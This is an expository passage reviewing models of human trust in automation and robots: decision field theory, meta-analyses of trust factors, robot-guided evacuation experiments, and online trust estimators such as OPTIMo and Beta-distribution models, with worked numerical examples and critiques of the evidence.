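Raeth and Reising then ran the model through an imaginary attack mission with two failures. It predicted that an experienced pilot would leave 29% of the work to the assistant during the first failure and 14% during the second, while an inexperienced pilot would leave 41% and 34%. No pilots took part, and the difference between the experienced and inexperienced pilot comes largely from the weights that Raeth and Reising assigned to each. They acknowledged this and described the model as a preliminary step towards tests with pilots.

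Better data would have fixed some of these problems but not the basic one, which is that the model predicts how much work a pilot is likely to hand over, even if that is too much or too little. An assistant that followed the prediction would reproduce the pilot's overtrust or undertrust. Raeth and Reising recognised that recommending the best division of work would be a fundamentally different use of the model, and would require it to calculate how the division affects performance. The assistant would also need to know the pilot's level of trust during the flight, which later researchers have tried to infer from behaviour instead of ratings.

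### Decision field theory

Gao and John Lee wanted a model that was based on a psychological theory of choice and also fit the data well. They started from decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend had developed to describe how people decide under uncertainty. In this theory, a person's attention shifts between possible outcomes, and a preference builds until it is strong enough to act on.

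Gao and Lee give an example with made-up payoffs. Automatic control loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if the fault affects manual control. Manual control gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. If an operator gives 30% of their attention to the possibility of an automation fault, automatic control looks worth 200 points (0.3 × −500 + 0.7 × 500) and manual control looks worth −80, so the preference moves towards automation by 280. If the operator then remembers a recent breakdown and gives that possibility 70% of their attention, the preference moves back by 280.

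The original theory covers a single decision. An operator in a plant makes a long series of them, and each affects what the operator sees next. Gao and Lee therefore changed the theory in two ways. The original formula for preference is:

preference(n) = (1−s) × preference(n−1) + d + noise

Here d is the average advantage of automation over manual control, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old preferences fade. If d is constant, preference settles at d/s, so someone with a longer memory (a smaller s) ends up with a more extreme preference. Gao and Lee multiplied d by s, which makes preference settle at d, the value a person should reach given enough time to judge the two options correctly.

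They also split preference into trust and self-confidence, which follow matching equations:

T(n) = (1−s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + noise

SC(n) = (1−s)SC(n−1) + sM(n) + noise

B(n) is what the operator currently believes about the automation's capability, and M(n) is what they believe about their own. At each step, trust moves a fraction s of the way from its old value towards the belief. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives preference:

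T(n) − SC(n) = (1−s)[T(n−1) − SC(n−1)] + s[B(n) − M(n)] + noise

This is the revised preference formula, with the believed advantage of automation in place of d. It agrees with Lee and Moray's finding that people compare their trust with their self-confidence.

For example, an operator with s = 0.1 might start with a trust of 0.8 and a steady self-confidence of 0.6. After a serious failure, the operator's belief about the automation's capability drops at once to 0.4. Ignoring noise, trust in the next step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. It then falls to 0.724, 0.692, 0.662, 0.636, 0.613 and 0.591. Trust therefore takes seven steps to fall below self-confidence, even though the operator believed right after the failure that the automation was less capable than they were. With s = 0.5, the value that Gao and Lee used for the plant, it would take two steps.

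Even then, the operator may not switch, because the model moves someone from automation to manual only when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the operator in the example would switch in the 14th step. Gao and Lee used a threshold of 0.27. Trust in the example never falls more than 0.2 below self-confidence, so with their threshold this operator would switch only if noise caused it. Without a threshold, the simulated operators switched modes repeatedly within a trial, which real operators rarely did.

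### What the operator can see

Beliefs have to come from somewhere, and this is the part of the model that a designer can most plausibly affect. When information about the automation's capability C is available, belief moves towards it:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b1) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

The number b1 represents the display's transparency. A perfectly transparent display has b1 = 1, so belief matches capability at the previous step. With b1 = 10, belief moves only a tenth of the way toward that capability at each step.

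In the earlier example, belief fell to 0.4 at once. If instead the automation's real capability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the operator must learn this from the display, the delay before trust falls below self-confidence depends on b1. The other numbers are the same as before, with s = 0.1.

| Display | b1 | Step in which trust falls below self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly transparent | 1 | 7 |
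| Fairly clear | 2 | 8 |
| Poor | 10 | 16 |
| Almost uninformative | 100 | 79 |

In this example, improving a very bad display makes a very large difference, but going from a fairly clear display to a perfect one saves only one step. The remaining seven steps come from the operator's inertia, which the display does not change.

When no information is available, belief drifts back towards the operator's initial belief at a rate set by another parameter, b0. This matters for automation that operators can judge only while using it. Gao and Lee's example is the sorting function of a photocopier. An air traffic controller, by contrast, can see how well a radar is working without acting on what it shows.

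Suppose a photocopier's sorter jams and a user starts sorting by hand. If their first impression of the machine was good, their belief in it gradually recovers and they may try the sorter again, whether or not anyone has repaired it. In Gao and Lee's simulation, operators returned to repaired automation sooner when they could observe it all the time. Gao and Lee suggest this could explain why some experiments found a quick recovery after faults and others, including Lee and Moray's, did not.

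A designer could act on this by showing the operator what the automation would do while the operator is in manual control. For example, a pump controller could display the setting it would have used. This would be only partial evidence, because nobody would see how the plant would have responded, but it would give the operator some reason to change their mind.

### How well the evidence supports the model

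Gao and Lee compared their model with an experiment that Katrina See had run on the juice plant with 24 people. The control system always started in automatic mode, and faults in automatic or manual control grew larger from one trial to the next. The experiment also varied the interface, with some operators hearing continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant and others hearing unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

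Those figures are less impressive than they look because Gao and Lee chose several of the parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data. They also changed one parameter at a time in a condition where the chosen values gave a fit of 79%. Setting s to 1, which removes trust's own inertia, lowered the fit only to 77%. Changing b1 from 2 to 1, which represents a perfectly transparent display, raised it to 80%. They had ruled out 1 because the plant was not perfectly transparent. The data support some parts of the model more strongly, since the fit fell to 35% with an almost uninformative display and to 6% with no threshold.

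The experiment provides very little evidence about automation that people can judge only while using it, so the photocopier case is supported mainly by a simulation. Because every trial began in automatic mode, Gao and Lee treated the operators as always having information about the automation, and the parameter for drifting back to first impressions hardly affected the fit.

See's experiment found that operators calibrated their trust better with the informative sound than with the noise. This is direct evidence for an assurance that designers could build, and it holds even if the model is wrong. But the comparison may overstate the sound's benefit, because meaningless noise could have distracted operators who would have done well in silence.

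A designer also cannot look up b1 for a display that does not exist yet. Gao and Lee set it to 2 for the informative sound and 10 for the noise because those values fitted what operators did. To get a value for a new alarm or gauge, someone would have to build it and watch people use it. They would also need a figure for the automation's true capability, which Gao and Lee inferred from the size of the faults they already knew about. An engineer with a complex system in the field has no such list of faults, and one number may not describe a machine that is good at some tasks and bad at others.

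Results from a pasteurisation plant may also not apply to the machines most people use. Pak (2017) points out in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that consumer automation seldom needs constant monitoring or puts anyone's job or safety at risk. A designer has far fewer chances to correct a mistaken belief in someone who glances at a household device twice a day than in an operator who watches a pump for hours.

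## A robot guide in a staged fire: factor models and behaviour under pressure

Someone leaving a burning building may meet a guide robot only once and have a few seconds to decide whether to follow it, whereas the operators of the juice plant had 60 trials to learn what their system could do. Researchers in human-robot interaction have often studied trust by listing everything about the robot, the person and the situation that might influence it, and then estimating how much each factor matters.

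### Human, robot and environment

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) sorted influences on trust into three groups. Robot factors consist of performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality and how human the robot looks. Human factors include expertise, workload and a general propensity to trust. Environmental factors concern the team and the task.

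They then averaged the results of earlier studies. Of the 29 they found from 1996 to 2010, 10 reported usable correlations and 11 reported usable experiments. A correlation, r, measures how closely trust and a factor vary together. For experiments they used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations. With a d of 0.71, the average person in the more trusting group trusts the robot more than about 76% of the other group does.

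Hancock and others published an update in 2021. Kalluri's *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reproduces the update's correlations, but gives the number of studies in the update as 69 in one place and 142 in another.

| Factor | r, 2011 | d, 2011 | r, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
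| Human factors | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Environmental factors | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

Performance ranks first in every column, and the larger update supports that ranking. The 2011 figures are less reliable than they look. The experimental figure for performance comes from two studies, and the correlation of 0.34 averages five studies whose results varied widely, with chance accounting for only about 3% of the variation. Hancock and colleagues also estimated each factor separately, so a designer can't add the figures to predict someone's trust.

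In nearly all the studies in the 2011 analysis, people reported their trust only once, after they had finished with the robot, so the studies did not record how trust changed while they were interacting with it.

### When the robot fails

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) varied the timing of a robot's failures. Participants operated a mobile robot and could choose how much of the driving to leave to it. In different runs, the robot became unreliable for a while at different points. These drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. In a regression, trust was more strongly associated with participants' own actions than with the robot's performance. This fits poorly with the meta-analyses, although people who share control of a robot may find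 it hard to tell its errors from their own.

In a second experiment, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) asked operators to report changes in their trust during the run (*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*). Trust fell after early failures, but a questionnaire at the end did not show the drop. The real-time reports also showed inertia, as in Lee and Moray's time-series model.

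Because trust has inertia, an early failure does harm that a final score doesn't capture. If a robot fails in the second minute of a ten-minute run, the operator makes most of their decisions with lowered trust, then fills in the questionnaire after several good minutes. If it fails in the ninth minute, the failure affects few decisions but is fresh in the operator's mind when they rate the robot. The final ratings could therefore favour the robot that failed early, even though its failure affected more decisions.

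Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided the driving, independently of their trust, so designers can use a display to improve reliance directly. A report on the wider project, listed in the grants database Grantome, adds that status feedback could raise trust but increased workload. It also states that operators who knew less about what was happening trusted the robot more; higher trust is not a good goal in that case.

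### Two virtual evacuations

Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner first studied robot guides on a computer screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), people recruited online had to find the exit of a maze-like office building. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a robot. The robot either went straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or stopped in the wrong corner. It behaved the same way in both rounds, but nobody told the participants this.

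In the emergency version, 129 people had 60 seconds to "survive". About 70% chose the robot in the first round. Of the 30 who had used a good robot, 29 chose it again, compared with 31 of the 60 who had used a bad one. The share of people who said they trusted the bad robot fell by 53%.

In the other version, 106 people could earn a one-dollar bonus that shrank the longer they took. Stated trust in the bad robots again fell by 53%, but 42 of 60 people chose them a second time. Some were curious, and others thought a poor guide was better than none. So the same drop in stated trust came with quite different drops in use in the two versions.

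People also have to notice bad performance before it can affect their trust. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped that failure from the experiment because it took too long.

### The fire alarm

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues moved their research to a real building. They told volunteers, mostly college-aged, to follow a robot to a conference room to read an article and take a comprehension test. The robot had an unlit "Emergency Guide Robot" sign on its side, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* A hidden researcher steered it. The robot guided 13 participants efficiently and took the other 13 on a roundabout route, which could include entering the wrong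 room and circling it twice, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

While the participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot with its sign lit, directing them towards the back of the building. Robinette told WUSF (2016) that the back door was unmarked and participants had not known about it. They could also leave by the front door they had come in through, which had an emergency exit sign.

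All 26 participants who left the room and faced the choice followed the robot. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, but two stayed in the room and the researchers excluded two others for unrelated reasons.

Wagner, one of the researchers, summarises what participants reported afterwards in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. They said they had trusted the robot and concentrated on it, and few had noticed the exit sign. They also gave the emergency low scores for realism.

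The researchers then ran small additional conditions in which the robot performed worse. It stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, or it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture in the way. Robinette told WUSF that 37 of 42 people followed the robot across all conditions. Of the other five, two stood with the robot and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the original 26 participants, 11 of 16 followed. Only six people saw the robot point to the dark room, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. Even so, errors during the emergency were the only thing the researchers found that stopped anyone from following.

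### Why did they follow?

If a robot's performance determines trust, and trust determines reliance, people who have just had a bad guide should be less likely to follow it. In the virtual emergency, about half of them refused. In the real building, all 13 people with the roundabout robot followed it. If each had had a 50% chance of refusing, this would happen only about once in 8,000 experiments (0.5 to the power of 13), so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But 13 is a small group, and the result is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 20%.

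The bad guidance may still have reduced trust. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so the experiment couldn't detect a difference in trust that was too small to change anyone's choice. In terms of Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence, a person may trust the robot less after the detour but still trust it more than their own ability to find a way through smoke.

There are several other explanations. Georgia Tech's press release, *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), suggests that the robot became an authority figure, which people under time pressure were more likely to trust. The researchers also considered that participants may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment, according to The Christian Science Monitor. *The Development of Overtrust*, a later paper, proposes that danger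 makes people more willing to hand over responsibility.

The main experiment varied only how well the robot had guided people to the room, so it cannot separate these explanations. The researchers could have tested deference to authority by removing the robot's sign, and time pressure by offering the same choice of exits without an alarm. The low realism scores are consistent with participants feeling safe and make fear a less likely explanation. A simpler explanation is that some participants may never have compared the two exits because they did not notice the exit sign.

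Wagner's slides describe a later study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students did not know that they were in an experiment, and 80% opened the door when the robot had an excuse. Fifteen said afterwards that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in. So people may comply with a robot even when they do not believe they are in a safe experiment. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), an unannounced smoke alarm interrupted an experiment with 112 subjects, and about 95% of participants followed a robot towards a distant, less familiar exit. The 2016 result was evidently not due to chance, but these later studies do not explain why it occurred.

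In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) argues that people in emergencies are tense and easily influenced, and react to a robot without considering its performance. He also warns against assuming that laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies. The behaviour of participants who found the staged fire unconvincing is weak evidence for either claim about real emergencies.

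### Apologies and explanations

Designers can decide what a robot does after an error they failed to prevent. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested short messages in a virtual office evacuation, after the robot had led people to a room by a roundabout route. The robot might apologise, promise to be a better guide, or say that its programmers had given it the wrong map. It could also state a fact, such as that the other exit was blocked.

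The timing of the message mattered. A chart in Wagner's slides shows trust at 23% when the message came right after the mistake and 70% when it came just before the person had to choose an exit, although the slides do not define the percentage. People also needed time to take the message in.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested a harder case, in which the robot pointed one way and a simulated crowd went another. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot.

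*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much trust a robot regains after a failure. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks or counted those left in storage. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust recovered by 44% in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. If a failure had lowered trust by 20 points, for example, a 44% recovery would restore about nine. Most of the recovery came from questionnaire items about interaction and communication, and people's opinion of the robot's competence recovered only in part. This seems reasonable, since an apology is very little evidence that the robot will navigate better.

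Trust repair also seems to have a limit. Kalluri cites experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore people's view of a robot after it had violated their trust three times.

A repair message can also do harm. "I fixed my camera" is useful if it is true, but if the camera is still broken, the message will encourage someone to follow the robot to the wrong exit. In the 2016 experiment, people followed a bad guide even without an apology, so a message that raised their trust further would have been the wrong remedy.

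### Simulated teams

Kalluri tried to turn the factor list into something a designer could experiment with by building an agent-based simulation, a program that gives each simulated person and robot its own properties and rules and lets them interact. The people have a propensity to trust, some expertise, and a current level of trust and stress. The robots have fixed levels of reliability, transparency and warmth. People and robots work in teams of two to ten, and each success or failure changes the people's trust.

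Kalluri compared the simulation with eight correlations from the 2021 meta-analysis. Four of the simulated values fell within the published margins of error, and the factors ranked in a similar order to the published one (rank correlation 0.83). Reliability accounted for 35% of the variation in trust and 93% of the variation in task success.

Trust was highest, at 73.2, in a scenario where the robot was unreliable and had the lowest task success rate, 33.4%. It was lowest, at 38.2, in a scenario about recovering trust, which had the highest productivity. The simulated people's trust was badly calibrated, even though reliability influenced it more than any other factor did. When trust depends on several factors, favourable values for the other factors can offset poor reliability.

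That warning is useful, but it comes from a simulation in which people react according to Kalluri's rules, and nobody observed such a team. The simulation also failed to reproduce the well-known pattern, found in the meta-analysis, that failures lower trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. In the simulation this ratio was only 0.07 to 0.55, which Kalluri attributes to trust repair.

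### From a list of factors to the next action

The meta-analyses can help a designer decide where to spend money. A team with a fixed budget should probably improve a guide robot's navigation before its face. Hancock and colleagues note that designers can directly change both a robot's performance and its attributes. A manager who sees the figures may also conclude that training people to trust an unreliable robot is the wrong approach.

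Factor models are far less useful for deciding what a robot should do during an emergency. Suppose the robot has just led someone into the wrong room and the alarm goes off. It could apologise, explain the error, point to the back exit, or switch off its sign and send the person to the front door. A correlation of 0.60 between performance and trust does not help it choose, because its past performance is already fixed. It would need to estimate how much this person trusts it now, how each action would change what they do, and how likely its own map is to be right. Later researchers built the first two estimates into robots that plan around a person's trust.

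Robinette, quoted in R&D World, wants robots to be able to tell people when not to trust them. An evacuation robot could do this simply by turning off its "Emergency Guide Robot" sign after a navigation fault. The 2016 experiment did not test this, so it is unknown whether people in smoke would notice that the sign was off.

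## Estimating an operator's trust while the machine is running

A robot guiding people through a smoke-filled building can't stop to ask them how much they trust it. Engineers have therefore tried to infer trust from events a machine can record while it runs, mainly its own successes and failures and the moments when the operator takes over.

### OPTIMo: reading trust from takeovers

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) in 2015 to estimate the trust of people who supervise a robot and occasionally take over from it. Xu (2016) describes the model in full in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* and tests it on a simulated drone. The drone films the ground and steers itself along a boundary, such as a coastline, a highway or a forest path. The supervisor watches the video and can override the steering with a joystick.

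The software divides the flight into short windows, usually of three seconds, and treats trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1. It connects that number to four things it can record:

- The drone's performance moves trust up or down from one window to the next.
- Takeovers are more likely when trust is low or has just dropped, or when the supervisor has some other reason to steer, such as a new target.
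- Button presses report that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. The model allows for people pressing the wrong button, which they often did when prompted.
- Ratings, which the supervisor gives between flights, equal trust plus some random error.

For performance, the rule is:

expected trust = previous trust + b + w × performance + d × change in performance

Performance is 1 if the drone tracks the boundary and 0 if it fails. Actual trust varies randomly around the expected value. The three coefficients differ from person to person. For one participant they were b = −0.0089, w = 0.0153 and d = 0.0029, so trust rose by 0.0064 in each window of steady good tracking. It fell by 0.0118 in the first window of a failure and by 0.0089 in each later window. With these numbers, a 30-second failure lowers trust by about 0.09, and the drone needs 42 seconds of good tracking to recover the loss.

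For the same participant, the chance of a takeover in any window was:

probability of takeover = S(131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9,887 × change in trust + 83.84 × outside reason)

S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with S(0) = 50%. The outside reason is 1 when the target changes and 0 otherwise. If trust is steady at 0.80, the sum in the brackets is 5.5 and the probability of a takeover is 99.6%. It falls to 9% at a steady 0.85 and to nearly zero at 0.90.

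The software combines all this using Bayes' rule, as the convoy vehicle does to estimate its pursuer's position. It keeps a probability for each of 300 possible trust levels. In every window, it shifts those probabilities according to the drone's performance, multiplies each by how likely the supervisor's behaviour would be at that level, and rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose trust can only be a steady 0.80 or a steady 0.85, and the two levels are equally likely. If the supervisor takes over, the probability that trust is 0.80 rises from 50% to 92% (0.996 divided by 0.996 + 0.088). If the supervisor does nothing for three seconds, the probability that trust is 0.85 rises to more than 99%. A takeover to follow a new target barely changes the probabilities, because the last term makes such a takeover nearly certain at either level.

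The coefficient on change in trust is so large that a drop of 0.004 makes a takeover almost certain, even from full trust. A single failed window usually causes a bigger drop. For this participant, then, the fitted model is close to the much simpler rule that the supervisor takes over whenever the drone fails.

### How accurate OPTIMo is

Xu tested the model on 21 robotics researchers, who each flew ten short recorded sessions and rated their trust after every one. During the flights, the gamepad vibrated every five to ten seconds to prompt them to press a trust button. The software learned each person's coefficients from the first five sessions and predicted their ratings in the other five.

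| Model | Typical error in predicted trust (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| OPTIMo, one window per session | 0.12 |
| Lee and Moray's equation, fitted to everyone together | 0.14 |
| OPTIMo, three-second windows | 0.16 |
| Lee and Moray's equation, fitted to each person | 0.32 |

The better result for Lee and Moray's equation came partly from an extra measure Xu added, which recorded when the boundary was out of the drone's view. The equation probably did badly on individuals because five ratings are too few to fit it. OPTIMo draws more information from each person by also using takeovers and button presses, and it can update its estimate every few seconds.

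A model can have an average error of 0.16 and still fail to track how a person's trust rises and falls. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings of only a third of the participants, although a correlation must be strong to reach significance with five ratings per person. A running total of the button presses correlated significantly with the ratings of 38%.

In a later study with 46 people, most of them less expert, the typical error was 0.14. In 73% of windows, the model also correctly predicted whether the supervisor would take over. The 73% is hard to judge without knowing how often people took over. If they took over in a quarter of the windows, a program that always predicted "no takeover" would be right 75% of the time.

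The 21 researchers flew each scenario twice. They took over about as often the second time, but their trust ratings changed. Takeovers alone therefore don't reflect all the trust people report, so the model must also include the ratings.

### The Beta-distribution model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, left out takeovers and predicted trust from the machine's record of successes and failures. They describe trust after each task with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β. Here α stands for accumulated good experience and β for accumulated bad experience. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

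predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. Each person has their own starting values for α and β and their own w_s and w_f.

For example, an operator with α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust of 0.80. If w_f is 4, one failure raises β to 6 and trust drops to 8/14, or 0.57. If w_s is 1, it then takes 16 successes in a row to raise α to 24 and return trust to 0.80.

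With ten times as much experience behind them (α = 80 and β = 20), the same operator also starts at 0.80, but a failure lowers their trust only to 0.77. The model therefore reproduces the finding that trust settles down with experience. If the machine's reliability is r, trust eventually settles at:

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With the weights in the example, trust settles at 0.69 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and at 0.50 for one that is right 80% of the time. These levels aren't necessarily undertrust, because the harm from a missed threat may far outweigh the benefit of a correct report.

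Guo and Yang's model gives a failure from the first day as much weight as one from this morning, even if an engineer has since fixed the fault. They acknowledge that they assume the machine's ability stays constant. Lee and Moray's equation has the opposite weakness, because every past fault eventually stops affecting the trust estimate.

They tested the model on data from an earlier experiment, in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones flagged possible threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, they used the other 38 people's data to estimate what was typical, then added that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards.

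The typical error of Guo and Yang's model was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison was unfair to OPTIMo because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' performance, leaving out the takeovers that OPTIMo was designed to use. A tougher test of their own model would be to compare it with a program that repeats the person's last rating, which might do well once trust has settled.

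The error fell when people rated their trust more often, from 0.085 with a rating every 25 trials to 0.059 with one every second trial. Lengthening the initial training from five trials to 40 helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. Between ratings, the model does not use the operator's behavior, so if someone suddenly stops looking at the drones' reports, its estimate will not change until the next success, failure or rating.

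The model also fits some people better than others. Most participants' trust followed the drones' performance and then settled. Guo and Yang call a second group "oscillators", because their trust fluctuated in ways the model could not track, and a third group "disbelievers", because their trust stayed very low throughout. A record of the machine's successes is unlikely to help much in estimating a disbeliever's trust.

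People also hear about machines from each other. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the model to teams. If a teammate reports more trust in a drone than the listener has, the listener's α rises, and if the teammate reports less, β rises. The change is larger when the two ratings are further apart and when the listener trusts the teammate more. In an experiment with 15 pairs of people and two drones, the extension reduced the model's error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. These errors were measured on the same ratings used to fit the model, and extra coefficients always improve that fit, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that teammates' reports affect trust.

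### Signals from the body

A sensor on the operator's body could in principle provide data on trust between ratings. Guo and Yang describe work by Hu and colleagues, who used brain activity and the skin's electrical response to classify people as trusting or distrusting. Lu and Sarter used eye movements, including how long a person's gaze rested on one spot, and a follow-up study trained several standard classifiers on such data. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of traffic simulation, reports high accuracy for a classifier that combined physiological and behavioural measurements.

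A classifier that is accurate in one laboratory task may be less accurate in another. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues warn that the meaning of these signals depends heavily on the task, so researchers need either tightly controlled conditions or a lot of labelling by hand. For example, a driver may stare at the road because they distrust the car or because a child is standing on the kerb. The sensors can also be intrusive, and researchers still have to measure some people's trust in another way to train the classifier.

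### Trust, risk and workload in automated driving

A driver may switch off a car's automation because the road looks dangerous, even if their opinion of the car is unchanged. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, therefore model perceived risk and mental workload alongside trust. Each of the three follows an equation of the same form:

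next value = a × current value + b × task complexity + c

Task complexity is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold. About eight minutes of driving is enough to estimate the model's 12 parameters for each driver.

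Sixteen people drove a simulated car that could steer and control its own speed but needed a driver ready to take over. They rated trust, risk and workload when the car stopped at certain junctions. The model matched all three ratings to within 0.1 for nine of the 16 drivers. For 13, it reproduced whether the automation was on or off with more than 80% accuracy. For most drivers, the thresholds that mattered were for trust, risk or both.

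Those results come from the same data that Jeevanandam and Jain used to fit the model. They also took the seven drivers it fitted best, refitted it to the first half of each drive, and predicted the second half. Only one driver's ratings stayed within 0.1 of the predictions. The model predicted whether drivers used the automation with over 80% accuracy for four of the seven, but with only 36% accuracy for one. Even high accuracy can mean little, because for one driver in the original fit nothing ever crossed a threshold, so the model predicted the same choice throughout and was still right 90% of the time.

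The thresholds help interpret a trust estimate. An estimate of 0.6 on its own could indicate high or low trust, because people use rating scales differently. But if a driver's threshold is 0.7, then 0.6 means that trust alone would not lead them to switch the automation on.

### Bounds instead of a single value

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) replaces the single value with a range. OPTIMo needs to assume how likely errors of different sizes are, and a few minutes of driving provide little evidence about that. The newer method assumes only that errors stay within certain limits, and it keeps every value consistent with those limits and the driver's actions.

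Here is a simplified example for trust alone, with invented numbers. Trust is currently between 0.60 and 0.70. It could move by up to 0.02 in the next second, so the range widens to 0.58–0.72. The driver leaves the automation on, which this driver never does when trust is below 0.62, so the range narrows to 0.62–0.72. At the next junction the driver gives a rating of 0.70, which could be off by 0.05 either way, so the range narrows to 0.65–0.72.

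If no value fits everything, the model must be wrong somewhere. The software then widens the range and refits the model at the driver's next rating. This is useful in a safety system because it exposes at least some of the estimator's mistakes.

Jeevanandam and Jain tested the method on 20 drivers. They excluded three who never switched the automation on or off during the training part of the drive and two who crashed, and they list results for 14 of the remaining 15. For four drivers, the range was consistent with every later rating. For the other ten, at least one rating fell completely outside it. The bounds are guaranteed only if the training data include every kind of behaviour the driver will later show, a condition Jeevanandam and Jain call unrealistic.

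The ranges also varied greatly in size. For one driver, they agreed with every rating and covered only 0.4% of the possible values on average, which is an excellent result. For another, they also agreed with every rating but covered 38% of the possible values, and ranges that wide are much more likely to agree with a rating.

The estimates were more useful for predicting whether a driver would be using the automation later. Jeevanandam and Jain scored these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 60 seconds ahead, predictions using the estimates averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a standard probabilistic method and 0.68 for a model that ignored the driver's recent behaviour. At 15 seconds ahead, the scores were closer together, at 0.74, 0.72 and 0.67. All the differences are modest given how much scores varied between drivers.

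The automation in both driving studies never made an error, although the drivers did not know this. The results therefore don't show how well either method would track trust after the car did something dangerous, which is when an estimate would matter most.

### What the estimators leave out

These models include a few well-supported findings from psychology: trust carries over from one moment to the next, it follows performance, and in most people a failure changes it more than a success does. The equations omit much of the rest, including Lee and See's process and purpose. Xu told participants to judge only the robot's performance and set aside its intentions.

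OPTIMo's most serious omission is probably self-confidence, which had a large effect in Lee and Moray's experiments. If a supervisor takes over more often because their own steering has improved, OPTIMo will lower its estimate of their trust. A personal threshold can account for a constant level of self-confidence but not for changes in it.

All the models still depend on questionnaires. Xu's 46 participants spent about 20 minutes flying and rating their trust before the software had learned their coefficients. Guo and Yang's model needs occasional ratings to stay accurate, and the driving methods use ratings to fit the model and to correct it. The estimators reduce how often people have to be questioned, but any bias in their answers passes into the estimates.

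### An estimate needs a rule

To decide how to act on an estimate of the operator's trust, the machine also needs to estimate its own reliability in the conditions ahead. For example, a trust of 0.6 may be too low if a drone is about to follow a clear highway, but too high if it is about to lose sight of a coastline in fog.

Xu added a rule for acting on the estimate. When a supervisor's estimated trust fell sharply within about 15 seconds, the drone slowed down and smoothed its steering until the estimate recovered. The 46 participants flew with a mild version that reduced speed to 80%, a strong version that reduced it to 60%, and a drone without the rule. They ranked the mild version highest for trust and cooperation. They trusted the strong version least, and many found its slowness frustrating, so whether the rule helped depended on how strongly the drone responded.

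The study doesn't show that the estimate was necessary, because a drone that slowed down after every takeover might have done as well. The rule also responds to any sharp loss of trust, including one justified by the drone's performance. A robot could instead weigh the value of gaining trust against the risk of each action, as a table-clearing robot does in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018).

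## A table-clearing robot that plans around a person's trust

A robot arm and a person are clearing a table that holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot starts to reach for an object, and the person either lets it continue or moves the object by hand. The robot can handle all five objects, but people new to it often stop it when it reaches for the glass. Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis, Harold Soh, David Hsu and Siddhartha Srinivasa designed this task for *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*.

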